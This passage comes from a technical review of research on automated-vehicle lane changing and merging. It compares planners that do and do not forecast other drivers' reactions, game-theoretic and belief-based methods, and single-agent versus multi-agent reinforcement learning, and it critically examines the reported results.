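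Forecasting reactions does not by itself break the symmetry between two vehicles that want the same gap. If each predicts that the other will yield, both move in, and if each predicts that the other will insist, both stay out. Random hesitation resolves this only slowly. If each vehicle independently goes with probability one half, exactly one goes in half of the attempts, and both go in a quarter of them. A reliable solution must distinguish the vehicles, for example through radio communication or a convention that the one on the left gives way. Vehicles trained together might learn such a convention, but a vehicle trained alone among simulated drivers who never contest a gap from the far side has no incentive to learn one.

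Conventions can fail when some people don't follow them, as happened with the cafeteria robot. Trautman cites proofs that robots will not collide if they all follow the same mutual-avoidance rule. But when the researchers tried such a rule among people, according to the account that Trautman and Patel reproduce, the robot behaved erratically and failed to respond to a single person walking straight at it. This happened partly because the tracking was noisy, but also because the rule assumed that everyone else was following it.

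## Planning experiments: forecasts that ignore reactions against forecasts that include them

A planner can wait unnecessarily because it doesn't expect the driver behind to make room, or it can move into a gap that the driver is about to close. Researchers can measure both errors by changing the planner's forecast and keeping the rest of the planner the same, but few experiments do this. Most compare whole systems that differ in several respects, and almost all use simulated drivers with programmed reactions. If the planner's forecast comes from the same program as those reactions, a good result is weak evidence of how the planner would perform among human drivers.

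### How a planner uses a forecast of reactions

*Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control*, by Bae, Saxena and colleagues, describes a 2020 planner that combines MPC with SGAN, a neural network for forecasting how people move in crowded spaces. At each planning step, the planner draws 32 random sequences of steering and acceleration for the next 2.8 seconds and simulates each one. The network forecasts the neighbours' next positions from every vehicle's recent movements, then the planner moves the ego vehicle one step along the candidate sequence and feeds the new positions back into the network. If the ego vehicle edges over in one candidate, the forecast for that candidate can therefore include the lag vehicle slowing down. The planner discards any sequence that brings two vehicles too close, carries out the first step of the best-scoring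 sequence left, and starts again. If no sequence is left, it brakes as hard as it can.

Apart from small differences in where the sums begin and end, the planner minimises

$$\sum_{k}\Big[\lambda_D(x_k)\,D_k+\lambda_v(v_k-v_{\text{ref}})^2+\lambda_\delta\,\delta_k^2+\lambda_a\,a_k^2+\lambda_{\Delta\delta}(\delta_k-\delta_{k-1})^2+\lambda_{\Delta a}(a_k-a_{k-1})^2\Big]$$

subject to

$$\min_{p,q}\;\lVert c_{p,k}-\hat c_{i,q,k}\rVert-(r+r_i)\;\ge\;\varepsilon \qquad\text{for every neighbour } i \text{ and step } k.$$

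In the first expression, $D_k$ is the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of the target lane at step $k$. Its weight $\lambda_D$ grows as the vehicle's position $x_k$ approaches the end of the road. The other terms penalise departures from the desired speed $v_{\text{ref}}$, large steering angles $\delta$ and accelerations $a$, and sudden changes in either. The constraint covers each vehicle with three circles. The ego vehicle's circles have centres $c_{p,k}$ and radius $r$, neighbour $i$'s circles have forecast centres $\hat c_{i,q,k}$ and radius $r_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin.

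Other drivers' reactions can affect the plan only through $\hat c$. With a constant-speed forecast, $\hat c$ is the same for all 32 candidates, so the planner can only look for a gap that already exists. With SGAN, $\hat c$ varies between candidates, and the planner can choose a movement because it should open a gap. The constraint is hard, so no time saving can compensate for a predicted collision, but it is only as reliable as the forecast it uses.

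*A Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar scheme with nine predefined manoeuvres, which combine moving left, moving right or staying in lane with speeding up, slowing down or cruising. Its cost function counts departures from the desired speed by neighbouring vehicles as well as by the ego vehicle. This penalises the planner for making the lag driver brake, a penalty that the learned policies described earlier mostly lack.

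### An early comparison in dense traffic

Saxena and colleagues tested a learned policy against planners that ignore other drivers' reactions. The ego vehicle had to merge before a dead end. For the main results, they placed 60 vehicles on a three-lane road with gaps of 0.5 to 3 metres. They report 100 episodes for each setting, although a figure such as 90.5% implies that some settings had more.

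Saxena and colleagues' MPC baseline computes a six-second path to a point in the target lane and checks part of that path for collisions. If it finds none, the vehicle takes the first step of the path, and otherwise it brakes fully. They tried 50 versions, varying the distance to the target point, the fraction of the path to check, and whether the forecast treated other cars as parked or as holding their speed. The versions that treated other cars as parked did much worse. The table below gives the two best versions, which checked half and a quarter of the path.

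The learned policy makes no explicit forecast. A network with about 120,000 parameters receives the positions, speeds and headings of vehicles up to 50 metres ahead and behind, and sets how quickly the acceleration and steering angle change. Its reward favours reaching the target lane before the dead end, keeping to the desired speed and driving smoothly. The published reward formula has no separate penalty for a collision.

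| Traffic | Other drivers | MPC, half of path checked | MPC, quarter of path checked | MPC with SGAN | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Cooperative | 28% | 36% | – | 90% |
| Steady | Mixed | 31% | 24% | – | 90.5% |
| Steady | Aggressive | 23% | 18% | – | 87% |
| Stop-and-go | Cooperative | 23% | 26% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Stop-and-go | Mixed | 21% | 22% | 97% | 87% |
| Stop-and-go | Aggressive | 20% | 21% | 81% | 80% |

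A low success rate does not necessarily mean many crashes, because a run failed if the ego vehicle hit another vehicle, ran out of road, left the road or had not changed lanes after 40 seconds. Saxena and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind, so the learned policy, which failed in 10 to 20% of runs, could have crashed more often than a planner that mostly sat still. Even in the learned policy's successful runs, its closest approach to another vehicle averaged only 30 to 38 centimetres. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle executes the policy's actions blindly, without a guarantee against collisions, and suggest adding an overseer to check each action.

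The MPC baseline drove aggressively and caused collisions when it checked too little of its path, and froze when it checked too much. A four-metre car does not fit into a three-metre gap, so if all the other vehicles kept their speed and spacing, any path into the target lane would end in a collision. A planner that checks all six seconds therefore rejects every path until a gap happens to widen. One that checks only the first second can start the lane change, but it may detect the conflict too late to stop. Changing how much of the path is checked cannot tell the planner whether the lag driver will make room.

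The baseline's disadvantage could disappear when the gaps were larger. Saxena and colleagues also varied the number of vehicles and the spacing, testing 60 combinations. The baseline did better in one of them, by 95% to 93.5%, with 8-metre gaps and no stop-and-go traffic. An 8-metre gap leaves two metres at each end of the car, so the ego vehicle no longer needs other drivers to make room.

The SGAN column probably comes from a separate test, because its success rates, merging times and distances match those that Bae and colleagues published for their own experiment. Their planner only had to enter the target lane, whereas the others had to stay there for five seconds. It also had 50 metres of road, compared with 5 to 40 metres in the description of Saxena and colleagues' benchmark. The SGAN planner's higher success rates among cooperative and mixed drivers therefore don't prove that its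 method is better. It also took longer to merge, averaging 24 to 29 seconds compared with 16 to 18 for the learned policy.

Only the ego vehicle was learning when the winning policy was trained, and the other vehicles followed modified versions of the IDM and MOBIL, so the result is not a victory for multi-agent methods, though it can be misread as one. Unlike the MPC baseline, the policy had practice among drivers who react. It was also tested in the kind of traffic it had trained in. The "aggressive" drivers may ignore a vehicle waiting at the edge of their lane, but the simulator makes every driver yield to a vehicle directly in front. A policy can exploit that rule by pushing in, which may be why the winning policy's success rate barely fell among aggressive drivers.

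### Changing only the forecast

Bae and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment, changing only the forecast while keeping their planner and simulated traffic the same. They did 100 runs for each combination. The third forecast was as good as possible because it used the simulator's own driver model to predict what each neighbour would do.

| Forecast | Cooperative drivers | Mixed drivers | Aggressive drivers |
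|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 96% | 90% | 48% |
| SGAN | 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Simulator's own driver model | 99% | 97% | 89% |

Among cooperative drivers, the choice of forecast changed the success rate by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance in 100 runs. Among aggressive drivers, the learned forecast raised the success rate by 33 points, far too much to be chance. Bae and colleagues explain that cooperative drivers make room even when the ego vehicle approaches clumsily, whereas it must position itself precisely to get an aggressive driver to slow down.

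No run ended in a collision, so in this experiment ignoring reactions left the ego vehicle stuck in its lane but did not make it crash. The constant-speed planner kept further from other vehicles than the SGAN planner, with a mean closest distance of 58 centimetres against 42 among mixed drivers. The perfect forecast gave a high success rate and the largest distances, 61 centimetres in the same traffic. Forecasting reactions therefore helped the vehicle to merge, but forecasting them imperfectly brought it closer to other vehicles. SGAN's average error on its training data was 1.9 metres, in traffic where the minimum spacing was 1 to 3 metres.

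MPC with a constant-speed forecast succeeded in 18 to 36% of steady-traffic runs in Saxena and colleagues' test and in 48 to 96% in Bae and colleagues'. The tests differ in several ways, but the forecast alone cannot explain the gap. The planner's objective is a more likely cause. Bae and colleagues penalise distance from the target lane at every step, so the vehicle creeps as close to the lane as the constraint allows, where drivers notice it and slow down. The baseline in Saxena and colleagues' test commits to a full path into the lane or brakes hard.

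SGAN learned from simulations that used the same driver model as the test. Bae and colleagues kept the test scenarios out of the training data, so the network could not have memorised them. But neither the network's training nor the planner's test included drivers who behaved differently from that model. As in Saxena and colleagues' test, every simulated driver had to stop for a vehicle already in their path.

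Sheng and colleagues also tested the effect of the forecast alone, this time at higher speeds. Over 100 runs in traffic driven by the IDM and MOBIL, the ego vehicle averaged 16.01 m/s when its planner forecast reactions and 14.85 m/s when the same planner assumed constant speeds, a gain of 7.8%. The 14.8% gain reported in their abstract is over a vehicle that itself used the IDM and MOBIL. The other vehicles also averaged slightly more, 14.56 m/s against 14.31, so the ego vehicle did not gain by slowing traffic as a whole. An average over all vehicles could still hide one lag driver who had to brake hard, and these results cover efficiency, not collisions.

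*Lane-Change in Dense Traffic with Model Predictive Control and Neural Networks* (Bae, Isele and colleagues, 2024) tests the SGAN planner again in a more realistic form. The test uses CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and adds sensor noise. The planner compares smooth, ready-made trajectories instead of random sequences, and its safety margin accounts for recent forecasting errors. It completed all 100 runs in each of four kinds of traffic. Two other planners, one using a game tree and one estimating the probability of yielding from the lag vehicle's acceleration, completed 96 to 100% of 50 runs each. Both also account for other drivers' reactions, and a difference of four percentage points is two runs out of 50.

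The perfect score came from an easier test than the one in 2020, with an average initial spacing of 7.75 to 10 metres and a time limit of 80 seconds. It also depended on the ego vehicle knowing its own position accurately. In dense, aggressive traffic, success fell to 95% when the position error had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and to 60% when the error was five times larger. Similar errors in locating other vehicles lowered success by at most five percentage points, probably because SGAN had been trained on noisy positions. The simulated drivers again used the IDM, and the paper acknowledges that real drivers may behave very differently.

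### Planning when willingness to yield is hidden

These planners use one forecast for each candidate manoeuvre. A planner can instead represent its uncertainty about whether the lag driver will yield. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the Markov decision process to situations where the vehicle cannot observe part of the state. Here the hidden part is the driver's type, $\theta$, such as "cautious" or "aggressive". The planner maintains a belief $b(\theta)$, meaning a probability for each type, and updates it with Bayes' rule whenever it observes the driver's acceleration $u$:

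$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\frac{p(u\mid\theta,x)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(u\mid\theta',x)\,b(\theta')}$$

where $x$ is the positions and speeds of both vehicles. It then evaluates each action by its expected outcome under that belief, including the value of what the vehicle will learn by taking it. An exact solution requires too much computation when many vehicles are involved, so practical planners approximate it.

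Suppose a cautious driver would on average brake at 1 m/s² and an aggressive one would accelerate at 1 m/s², with random variation of standard deviation 1 m/s² around each. The planner initially gives each type a probability of 50%, then measures gentle braking of 0.5 m/s². That reading is 2.7 times as likely from a cautious driver, so the probability that the driver is cautious rises to 73%. Five such readings raise it to 99.3%. The planner of Qi and colleagues updates every 0.05 seconds and treats the variation at each step as independent, so five readings take a quarter of a second. A real driver's acceleration hardly changes in that time, so five readings contain little more information than one. A single brief touch of the brake could therefore raise the planner's probability that the driver is cautious to nearly 100%.

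Qi and colleagues tested their forms of MPC in the same ramp merge, with 300 runs against each type of driver. They also built a controller that switches between three of these planners. The table gives the share of runs in which the ego vehicle merged in front of the other vehicle, along with average distances and times.

| Planner | Merged in front | Closest distance (m) | Time to complete (s) | Computing time (s) |
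|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the worst case | 1.0% | 4.13 | 5.85 | 0.047 |
| Several futures, no reactions | 4.6% | 1.99 | 5.22 | 0.324 |
| Several futures with reactions | 24.6% | 2.67 | 4.93 | 0.431 |
| Reactions, with a reward for probing | 47.3% | 3.11 | 4.62 | 0.434 |
| Reactions, with planned learning | 43.0% | 3.02 | 4.65 | 1.148 |
| Switching | 44.8% | 3.24 | 4.67 | 0.313 |

Including reactions raised the share of merges in front from 4.6% to 24.6% and increased the closest distance. Learning the driver's type roughly doubled that share, to 47.3%. Half the simulated drivers were aggressive, so this is close to what one would expect if the ego vehicle went ahead of nearly all the cautious drivers and waited for the rest. The best planners finished only about 1.2 seconds sooner than the most conservative one.

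None of the planners had a collision, so this test cannot rank them by crash risk. This is partly because the simulated cautious drivers drop back from the ego vehicle and the aggressive ones pull ahead, so the two vehicles separate either way. No simulated driver stays level with the ego vehicle, fails to notice it or changes type halfway. The planner's model also contains exactly these two driver types, so the test shows how much a correct model helps but not how the planner would perform with an incorrect one.

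The switching controller is designed to reduce computing time. Qi and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 situations and labelled each with the simplest planner that performed nearly as well as the best. They then trained a small network to choose a planner from the vehicles' positions and speeds and the current belief, with a heavier penalty for choosing one that was too simple. The network chose the worst-case planner in 56.3% of steps, the reactive planner in 42.3% and the planner with planned learning in 1.4%.

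In one run, the controller used this last planner only long enough to accelerate briefly and see whether the other driver gave way. The driver did, and the ego vehicle merged in front, whereas the simpler planners merged behind. At a junction without signals, the switching controller went first in 46.2% of runs, compared with 23.9% for the reactive planner and 2.6% for the worst-case one. Strong interaction may therefore matter in only a few moments of a drive, but the network has to recognise those moments. Even the switching controller has an average computing time of 0.313 seconds. If that figure is for a single step, it is well above the 0.05-second interval between the controller's decisions.

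### Treating the merge as a game

A planner can also infer another driver's choice from that driver's presumed interests. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) does this with a matrix game, a table that scores each combination of the players' choices. The ego vehicle chooses a five-second sequence of decisions about which of three gaps to aim for and whether to keep its lane, change lanes or drive along a probing line between the two lanes. The planner treats the surrounding traffic as one player, which either yields or asserts itself. The planner simulates every combination, scores it for safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the target lane, and searches the table for a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, it picks the one with the best total score.

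In these internal simulations, the lag vehicle follows a version of the IDM that responds before the ego vehicle has entered the lane. It treats the ego vehicle as if it were already in front, but at an exaggerated distance

$$d=|\Delta x|\;\beta^{\,2|\Delta y|/w}$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances along and across the road, $w$ is the lane width and $\beta$ represents reluctance to yield. With $\beta=2$, an ego vehicle 10 metres ahead counts as 40 metres ahead when it is a full lane to the side, 20 metres when it is half a lane away, and 10 metres once it is in the lane. A higher $\beta$ makes the driver ignore it for longer.

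The planner also estimates the probability that the others will yield, and multiplies the cost of each of their options by one minus that option's probability. Suppose that, if the ego vehicle merges, the others' cost is 4 for yielding and 3 for asserting. If both options are equally likely, the adjusted costs are 2 and 1.5, so the planner predicts that they will assert. If the estimated probability of yielding rises to 70%, the adjusted costs become 1.2 and 2.1, and the planner predicts that they will yield. This shortcut is convenient, but it treats a guess about what drivers will do as a fact about what they prefer, so an error in the estimate directly affects the equilibrium.

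Zhang and colleagues compared three planners in CARLA, with 200 runs each at two traffic speeds. All failures were collisions. One planner was their own. Another used a Stackelberg game, in which the ego vehicle leads and the others respond to it. The third, EPSILON, is an earlier system that simulates several combinations of behaviour and picks the trajectory that scores best.

| Traffic speed | Nash equilibrium | Ego vehicle as leader | EPSILON |
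|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 m/s | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| About 10 m/s | 5% | 11% | 30% |

At the higher speed, these collision rates correspond to 10, 22 and 60 crashes, while the average time to merge was almost the same for all three planners. All three account for reactions, so doing so is not enough to make a merge safe. The experiment did not include a planner whose forecast ignored reactions, so it cannot show whether ignoring them would have been worse.

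The simulated traffic makes this test harder and more informative than most. The drivers in the target lane followed a different variant of the IDM from the one in the planner, with selfish settings, and they predicted the ego vehicle's movement by assuming it would hold its speed. The mismatch is still mild, since both models are variants of the IDM, yet the best planner crashed in one merge out of twenty.

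### Edging over and watching the response

The probing line in that game reflects what human drivers routinely do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) build a planner around this behavior in *Interactive Trajectory Planner for Mandatory Lane Changing in Dense Non-Cooperative Traffic*. The ego vehicle starts moving sideways before the gap is large enough, provided that it can still return. It continues if the lag driver slows down, and otherwise goes back to its lane and looks for another chance.

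Despite its name, this planner does not forecast reactions. It assumes that each neighbour will hold its latest speed for the next four seconds, and it makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. If the lag vehicle slows from 5 to 4 m/s, the next forecast uses 4 m/s, so the predicted gap ahead of that vehicle is larger. The ego vehicle thus influences other drivers and responds to what they do, but the planner cannot count on a reaction that has not begun. This feedback between the ego vehicle and other drivers may also be why constant-speed forecasts did so well among Bae and colleagues' cooperative drivers.

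Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed model of other drivers can itself cause accidents when real drivers depart from it. Their planner surrounds each neighbouring vehicle with an ellipse that the automated vehicle must not enter. If the ellipse is long, the automated vehicle may never find room to merge, and if it is short, the neighbour may leave it before the planner can respond. To find a plan within about 10 milliseconds, the planner penalises violations of these limits rather than forbidding them. It therefore checks the finished plan and, if necessary, makes the vehicle slow down and hold its lateral position.

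The test used eight surrounding vehicles, initial speeds of 0.5 to 5 m/s and gaps of 4 to 10 metres. Liu and colleagues report successful lane changes throughout this range, but they give no success rate and do not compare the planner with any alternative. Although they call the traffic non-cooperative, each simulated driver brakes as hard as possible when a vehicle enters its path within a set distance. The ego vehicle therefore never meets a driver who would make the lane change dangerous by looking away or accelerating.

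Simulated drivers can be even more accommodating. Agarwal's (2020) master's thesis, *Safe Navigation in Dense Traffic Scenarios using Reinforcement Learning as Global Guidance*, combines the two approaches by using a learned policy to set a target speed and MPC to find a path that respects the collision limits. In his simulator, the program gives the other drivers the ego vehicle's future plan and they react to it, whereas people on a road can judge only from the vehicle's movements and indicators.

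### When the automated vehicle is the one behind

Forecasts also matter when another vehicle cuts in front of the ego vehicle. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this in CARLA. A vehicle stuck behind a slower one moves into the ego vehicle's lane, leaving little room. The predictor uses cues such as sideways movement, distance from the lane marking and time to collision with nearby vehicles. Once it predicts a lane change, the ego vehicle treats the other vehicle as already in the new lane. The ego vehicle then either brakes according to the IDM or moves to another lane if that is less risky.

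Without the prediction, the ego vehicle started braking 0.97 seconds before impact and crashed, but with the prediction it responded about 2.5 seconds earlier and avoided the collision. Peak braking before the moment of impact was 6.4 m/s² without prediction, 4.4 m/s² with early braking and 0.6 m/s² when the ego vehicle changed lanes. Each strategy was run only three times, and the figures come from one representative run. Only the vehicle that changed lanes had a third lane to escape into.

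The forecast is non-reactive because it does not depend on what the ego vehicle plans to do. The experiment shows the value of noticing a merging vehicle early, but it compares against a weak baseline, which ignores that vehicle until it is in the lane. The standard IDM does the same, so a lane-change planner trained or tested among standard IDM drivers meets lag vehicles that respond later and brake harder than an attentive person probably would.

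### Counting on others to yield

The main objection to interaction-aware planning is that it makes the ego vehicle's safety depend on other drivers cooperating. A planner that forecasts constant speeds enters a gap only if it is large enough without another driver braking, whereas a planner that forecasts braking can enter a smaller gap, which is safe only if the other driver does brake. Zhang and colleagues' results support the objection. Over both speeds, the planner that assumed it could lead had 34 collisions, against 12 for the one that searched for a Nash equilibrium. In a separate set of 500 simulated situations, the solution from the planner that assumed it could lead more often had the other drivers yielding.

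An automated vehicle can estimate each driver's willingness to cooperate while it drives. The belief update does this with two types of driver. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a cooperation score between 0 and 1 for the lag driver, based on that driver's style (aggressive, normal or conservative) and the current distances and speeds. A network uses the score to decide whether to change lanes, and MPC plans the movement.

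Their main test of the decision network uses recordings of real drivers on a Californian freeway, which avoids relying on simulated drivers that match the planner's model. They cut 5,295 two-second windows from 307 lane changes and tested whether the network could tell changing lanes from staying in lane. It was right in 96.98% of cases. A rule based on the IDM and MOBIL was right in 61.85%, but a standard transformer network without a cooperation score reached 96.51%. Without retraining, the decision network's accuracy fell to 82.28% on recordings of German motorways. As described, the training and test data are split by window and not by lane change, so similar windows from one manoeuvre may appear in both and inflate the 96.98% figure.

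High accuracy here means that the network's decisions usually matched those of the human changing lanes. When training the decision network, Qiu and colleagues learn the cooperation score from the lane changer's decisions, with a further term that pulls it towards a neutral 0.5. They do not compare the score with whether the lag driver actually yielded during this training. The score may reflect useful signs of willingness, but the classification results cannot confirm that, and the recordings have the same selection problem as any log of merges that people chose to make.

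Another reply is a contingency plan. Instead of betting on one response, the planner chooses a first move $u_0$ that leaves it a safe continuation in each case. With two possible responses, a simplified version is

$$\min_{u_0,\,u^{Y},\,u^{N}}\; b\,J(u_0,u^{Y})+(1-b)\,J(u_0,u^{N})$$

where $b$ is the probability that the driver yields, $J$ is the cost of a plan, and $u^{Y}$ and $u^{N}$ are the continuations if the driver does and does not yield. The collision constraint must hold in both branches. A strong belief that the driver will yield makes the first branch count for more in the cost, but it does not excuse an unsafe second branch.

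This answers much of the objection, but the plan covers only the responses its designer included, and only within its planning horizon. In Qi and colleagues' planners, the horizon is 15 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 0.75 seconds, and the tree of possible responses branches only over the first two steps. A separate safety filter, such as a control barrier function, can add protection, but it needs its own assumption about how hard the lag driver might accelerate or brake.

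The example from the start of the theory section shows the information available to a contingency plan at higher speed. The ego vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, and the lag vehicle is 20 metres behind, travelling at 25 metres per second. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres on each side, so it can drift towards the line at 0.5 metres per second for 1.5 seconds and remain in its lane. If the lag driver reacts after one second and brakes at 2 m/s², by the end of the drift the lag vehicle has slowed by 1 metre per second and the gap is 12.75 metres. If the driver does nothing, the gap is 12.5 metres and the ego vehicle can still stay in its lane.

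The difference in distance is only 25 centimetres, so the planner must decide based on a small change in speed over half a second. If it interprets that change correctly, the merge can go ahead and the vehicles end up 8.75 metres apart, as before. But the driver may have slowed for another reason. If that driver then accelerates at 1 m/s² and the ego vehicle holds its speed, they collide about 2.4 seconds later. A sound contingency plan would therefore need a way to avoid a collision both before and after the ego vehicle crosses the line.

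Slow traffic gives a planner more time to respond when a forecast is wrong. In traffic moving at about 3 m/s, the later planner of Bae and colleagues sometimes forecast that an aggressive driver would slow down when the driver did not. The ego vehicle then returned to its lane, waited and tried again, which partly explains the planner's perfect score. Liu and colleagues' attempts also began at low speeds, 5 m/s or less. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all three planners crashed more often when the traffic speed doubled from 5 to 10 m/s.

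## Learning experiments: policies trained alone and policies trained together

A researcher can change a planner's forecast of other drivers' behavior and leave the rest of the planner unchanged. A learned policy usually has no separate forecast to replace, because what it learns about other drivers from its training traffic is spread through the network. The comparable experiment is to train two versions of the policy, one alone among programmed drivers and the other alongside vehicles that are also learning. Many researchers recommend training policies together, but few have trained both versions and compared them.

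### How several vehicles learn at once

Zhou and colleagues simulated automated and human-driven vehicles on a 520-metre, two-lane motorway. Each automated vehicle observes only the nearby vehicles it detects. All the automated vehicles share one network, but they can behave differently because each gives it different observations. Sharing also gives the network more training data, since six learning vehicles provide six experiences per simulated second instead of one.

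The reward is harder to design. A vehicle that learns only from its own reward has little reason to make room for another. If every vehicle instead receives the total for the whole road, it can hardly tell whether the total rose because of its own action or because of something 300 metres away. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Zhou and colleagues compromise by averaging over the neighbourhood:

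$$R_i(t)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in G_i} r_j(t)$$

Here $R_i(t)$ is the reward that vehicle $i$ learns from, $r_j(t)$ is vehicle $j$'s own reward at time $t$, and $G_i$ is the group of $n_i$ vehicles made up of vehicle $i$ and its close neighbours. In the tests, averaging over this group produced higher rewards than averaging over the whole road at all three traffic densities, and the difference grew with the number of vehicles.

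Suppose a lane change raises the ego vehicle's reward by 2 points and lowers the reward of the automated vehicle behind it by 3. The ego vehicle should change lanes if it maximizes its own reward. If it maximizes the average for the two vehicles, which would fall by half a point, it should wait, much as a MOBIL driver with a politeness factor of 1 would. But the average includes only learning vehicles, because human drivers have no reward in this scheme. If a human is driving the vehicle behind, the 3-point loss is not counted and the ego vehicle should change lanes, whereas MOBIL counts that loss whoever is driving.

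Many multi-agent methods also use central training with separate execution. Ta, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Resolve Highway Conflict in Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Controls with Local State Attention*, apply it to motorway merging. During training, a second network called the critic receives the observations of all the learning vehicles and estimates their future reward. After each step, the program computes

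$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the combined observation, $V$ the critic's estimate, $r_t$ the shared reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step turned out better than the critic estimated. The program combines these values over several steps and makes the actions that led to better results more likely. The critic has no role after training, when each vehicle drives from its own observations.

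QMIX, the method that Mu, Zhang and Park (2026) use in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Planning in Mixed Traffic*, takes another route. Each vehicle's network gives its own possible actions a score $Q_i$, and a mixing network combines the scores into one for the group:

$$Q_{\text{total}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n),\qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{total}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

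The second condition means that a higher score for one vehicle can never lower the group's score. If each vehicle picks its own highest-scoring action, the combined choice therefore maximises the estimated group score. However, a vehicle's ranking of its actions in a given scene then cannot depend on what the others choose at that instant. In the merging game described earlier, the ego vehicle should merge if the lag vehicle yields and wait if the lag vehicle holds its speed. QMIX cannot represent both preferences exactly, though training can still settle on one of the two good combinations.

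### Letting the vehicles decide jointly

After central training, each vehicle still picks its action without knowing what the others are about to do. Bi, He and Sun (2024) object in *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing* that such vehicles still follow the single-agent pattern when driving, treating all surrounding vehicles as part of the environment. Their criticism concerns how the vehicles decide, and it would apply even if training had taught them to anticipate one another well.

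Their solution moves part of the decision to a shared network. Each automated vehicle first scores its five possible actions. If the traffic around it is fast, dense or uneven enough to count as urgent, the vehicle takes its own best action. Otherwise, it submits its top few actions to a global network, which receives the observations of all the automated vehicles and picks the best combination. This preselection keeps the problem manageable. Five vehicles with five actions each have 3,125 combinations, but only 32 if each submits two.

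Bi and colleagues removed one component at a time in simulated traffic with three automated and 15 human-driven vehicles. A collision ends a run early, so they treat longer runs as safer.

| Version | Mean length of run (limit 40 s) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.1 | 71.2 |
| Each vehicle decides alone | 26.8 | 58.5 |
| Global network decides for every vehicle | 21.0 | 40.0 |
| No forecast of neighbours' movements | 29.7 | 61.8 |
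| Simpler network | 26.5 | 59.2 |

Joint decisions clearly improved performance, but simplifying the network reduced it about as much as removing joint decisions did. Performance was worst when the global network made every decision. Bi and colleagues argue that this forces badly placed vehicles to help the group even when doing so leaves them worse off.

They give no collision rates, but minimums can be calculated from the average run lengths. If a run can last 40 seconds and the average with the full method is 35.1, at least 12% of runs must have ended early. That minimum assumes every crash happened at the very start of a run. For vehicles deciding alone, the minimum is 33%. Most crashes happen later, so the true rates are probably higher, and even the full method was far from safe.

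Joint decisions mattered less when there were few vehicles to coordinate. With two automated vehicles among eight human-driven ones, runs averaged 33.3 seconds under Double DQN, a standard method in which each vehicle decides alone, and 33.9 seconds under the full method. With five automated vehicles among 30, the averages were 23.6 and 28.8 seconds. Joint decisions explain only part of that difference, because the full method also had the better network and the forecasts.

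### Where the case against single-agent learning comes from

Papers on multi-agent training often begin by stating that single-agent training is inadequate. Zhou and colleagues' paper is an influential example. Bi and colleagues based their traffic densities on those in the paper, and Das and Won used its method as a baseline. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test a single-agent policy. They compared their method with three other multi-agent methods, using two random seeds and between one and six vehicles of each kind. Their main table reports rewards, not collisions. The rows below show their method and its closest rival, with the reported variation.

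| Method | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 58.0 ± 9.3 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.6 ± 8.2 |
| Multi-agent deep Q-network | 47.5 ± 27.9 | 51.6 ± 32.9 | 48.5 ± 24.1 |

They conclude that their method consistently outperforms the others, although the rival had the higher average at two of the three densities. They note that the rival's results varied more, which could mean unstable training or safety problems. The rewards are not enough to determine this. A collision subtracts 200 points, so the 16-point difference at high density could represent one extra collision in every 12 or 13 runs, or it could come entirely from speed and following distance.

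Zhou and colleagues claim that single-agent learning is unsatisfactory when several automated vehicles must coordinate, citing a 2018 paper by Hoel, Wolff and Laine on speed and lane-change decisions. Das and Won repeat the claim with the same citation. Mu and colleagues write that single-agent models pose "significant safety risks", but they neither cite evidence nor run a test. They also list collision rate among their measures but do not report it. Ta and colleagues state that multi-agent systems can surpass single-agent ones, but they compare only multi-agent methods. These experiments do not test the claim, which may still be true. A direct test would train one vehicle alone, install its policy in all the automated vehicles, and compare the result with that of joint training under the same reward.

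Zhou and colleagues show one example of cooperation, in which an automated vehicle slows down to make space and another speeds up and moves in ahead of it. The vehicle that slows down would have little reason to do so if it had learned only from its own reward.

### Training alone and together for the same merge

Yan and Liu made a more direct comparison, using the same reward and the same five random seeds for both kinds of training. The ego vehicle starts on a ramp and must merge into a single lane, with four vehicles in the target lane ahead of it and four behind. In the multi-agent version, all nine vehicles learn with a shared network. In the single-agent version, only the ego vehicle learns, and the others follow the IDM. Each vehicle controls only its acceleration, so the policy determines when the vehicle reaches the merging point but not how it steers.

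The multi-agent version is designed as a Markov potential game, the kind described earlier in which one common function tracks every vehicle's own gains. Yan and Liu aim for this with two kinds of reward. The first depends only on the vehicle itself and penalises acceleration and departures from 15 m/s. The second depends on a pair of vehicles and is the same for both, such as a penalty for a short time to collision. Leaving out the weights, the common function adds up

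$$\phi=\sum_i r_i^{\text{self}}+\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}$$

over each time step, and training tries to increase its total.

The proof assumes that when one vehicle acts differently, the other vehicles' trajectories stay the same. This is true of the mechanics of a single time step, because a car moves according to its own pedals, but not of a whole merge, because each trained vehicle observes the distance to the vehicles ahead and behind and can respond to them. The proof therefore does not clearly guarantee that these policies reach an equilibrium. Their training did stabilize, however, and the test results do not depend on the proof.

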